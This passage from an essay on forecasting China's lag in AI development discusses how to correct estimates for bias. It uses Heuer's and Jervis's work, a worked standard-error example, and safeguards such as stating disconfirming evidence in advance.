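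Which way it is safer to err also depends on the decision. Someone deciding how long the United States can safely slow down may want to err towards underestimating China's lag. Someone deciding whether to cut a safety test short may want to err towards overestimating it, because the worse mistake there is to hurry for no reason. Since a single padded figure can't serve both of them, they need an honest estimate with a range.

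### Are biases too hard to measure?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that nobody should correct for the slant because nobody knows its size. Heuer gives this objection some support. He compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which still look convincing to people who know how they work, and says that awareness of a bias doesn't by itself make perception more accurate.

Past forecasts are also too few and too varied to measure the slant precisely. Suppose nine old forecasts of China's lag overstated it by 4 months on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of 12 months. The standard error of the average would be 12/√9, or 4 months, so the true slant could plausibly be anywhere from overstating the lag by 12 months to understating it by 4. The real record isn't much longer, and it contains large errors in both directions.

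The objection matters little for the current lag, because a correction of six months hardly changes the answer. Where measurements are weak, one can respond to a possible slant by becoming less sure of the first guess without moving it. If the analyst in the earlier example keeps the guess of 12 months but raises its standard deviation from 6 to 10, the combined estimate moves closer to the measurement, falling from 8.4 months to about 8.2. The analyst doesn't need to know which way the commentators leaned to do this. For intentions and secret projects, there may be no good measurement to move towards, in which case the estimate should have a wider range.

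Feedback would help people learn how large their own errors are. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, emphasise the central role of feedback in research on how much confidence analysts should place in their judgements. But people can't learn from forecasts they remember only vaguely, because they have to reconstruct what they thought when they already know the outcome. To find out whether they underrate China, people can write down an estimate now, with a date and a range, and compare it with the tests a year later.

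Jervis proposed safeguards that don't require knowing the size of a bias. Decision-makers can say in advance what evidence would count against their view, much as Gwern did in November 2024. They can also have people argue for the unpopular explanation, preferably people who believe it. Jervis thought the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone in 1941 had had the task of showing that Japan would attack there.

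Jervis also advised people to be suspicious when several largely unrelated beliefs all support the same policy. Many people who want AI to slow down also think that China is far behind, that Beijing has no interest in AGI and that a treaty would hold. Their opponents often think that China is close, is racing to AGI and would cheat. Each of these beliefs needs its own evidence, and someone whose beliefs all favour one side may have adopted some of them because they support the policy. The beliefs may still be true. In 1939, the Finns who wanted to give in to Soviet demands thought that concessions would do little harm and that the Soviet Union would fight without them, and Jervis judged that they were probably right about both.
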